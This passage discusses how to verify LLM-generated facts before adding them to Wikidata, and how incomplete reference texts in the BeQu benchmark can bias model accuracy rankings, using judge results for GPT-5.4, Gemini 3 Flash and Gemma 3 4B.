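The strict check is the better choice for adding facts to Wikidata, because a false statement can spread to everyone who uses the data, and a true one can be added later. But the check can't be a lookup in Wikidata, since any fact it confirmed would already be there. It has to find a supporting text, preferably one an editor can cite. Under Wikidata's proposed verifiability policy, whoever adds a statement is responsible for its source, which in most cases should not be the corresponding Wikipedia article. If BeQu's judge found support for a fact only in Wikipedia, the fact would therefore need another source.

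A list of permitted relations is useful here even though it lowers recall. GPT-5.4 used 3,347 different relations for the 500 entities when it could choose freely, but only 64 with the Wikidata list, few enough for a person to match to Wikidata's properties by hand. An editor should still read the source before adding each fact. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that Wikipedia's editors have barred content generated by language models from articles, although that rule doesn't cover Wikidata.

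When ranking models, treating them equally matters more than checking every fact correctly. Giordano and Razniewski argue that BeQu's rankings are robust despite the incomplete texts because all models are checked against the same ones. But these texts can put a model that states more details at a disadvantage. Suppose two models are both 90% accurate. One states 20 main facts per entity, and the other states the same 20 plus 25 details. If the texts contain 95% of the true main facts and 40% of the true details, and the judge makes no mistakes, it will support 86% of the first model's facts and 58% of the second's.

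Something like this may have happened to Gemini 3 Flash, which stated more than twice as many facts per entity as GPT-5.4. The judge supported 64.0% of Gemini's facts and 84.4% of GPT-5.4's, but it contradicted similar shares, 8.8% and 6.7%. If the judge's decisions are right, Gemini's accuracy is between 64% and 91% and GPT-5.4's is between 84% and 93%, depending on how many undecided facts are true, so either could be more accurate. On the same assumption, GPT-5.4 is more accurate than Gemma 3 4B, whose range is 28% to 82%. Where the ranges overlap, people should check a sample of undecided facts from each model before ranking them.

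The broad check is more useful for estimating overall accuracy, but only with a manual sample that covers all three verdicts. If people checked only the undecided facts in the opening example and trusted the other verdicts, they would estimate accuracy at 79.8% with the strict check, which is almost exactly right, and at 83.5% with the broad one. Sampling the supported and contradicted facts as well removes that bias. In a large collection with the same proportions, sorting the facts by the broad check's verdict before sampling would reduce the hand checks needed for a given margin of error by 36%. Sorting by the strict check's verdict would reduce them by only 11%, because that check leaves 70% of the facts undecided.
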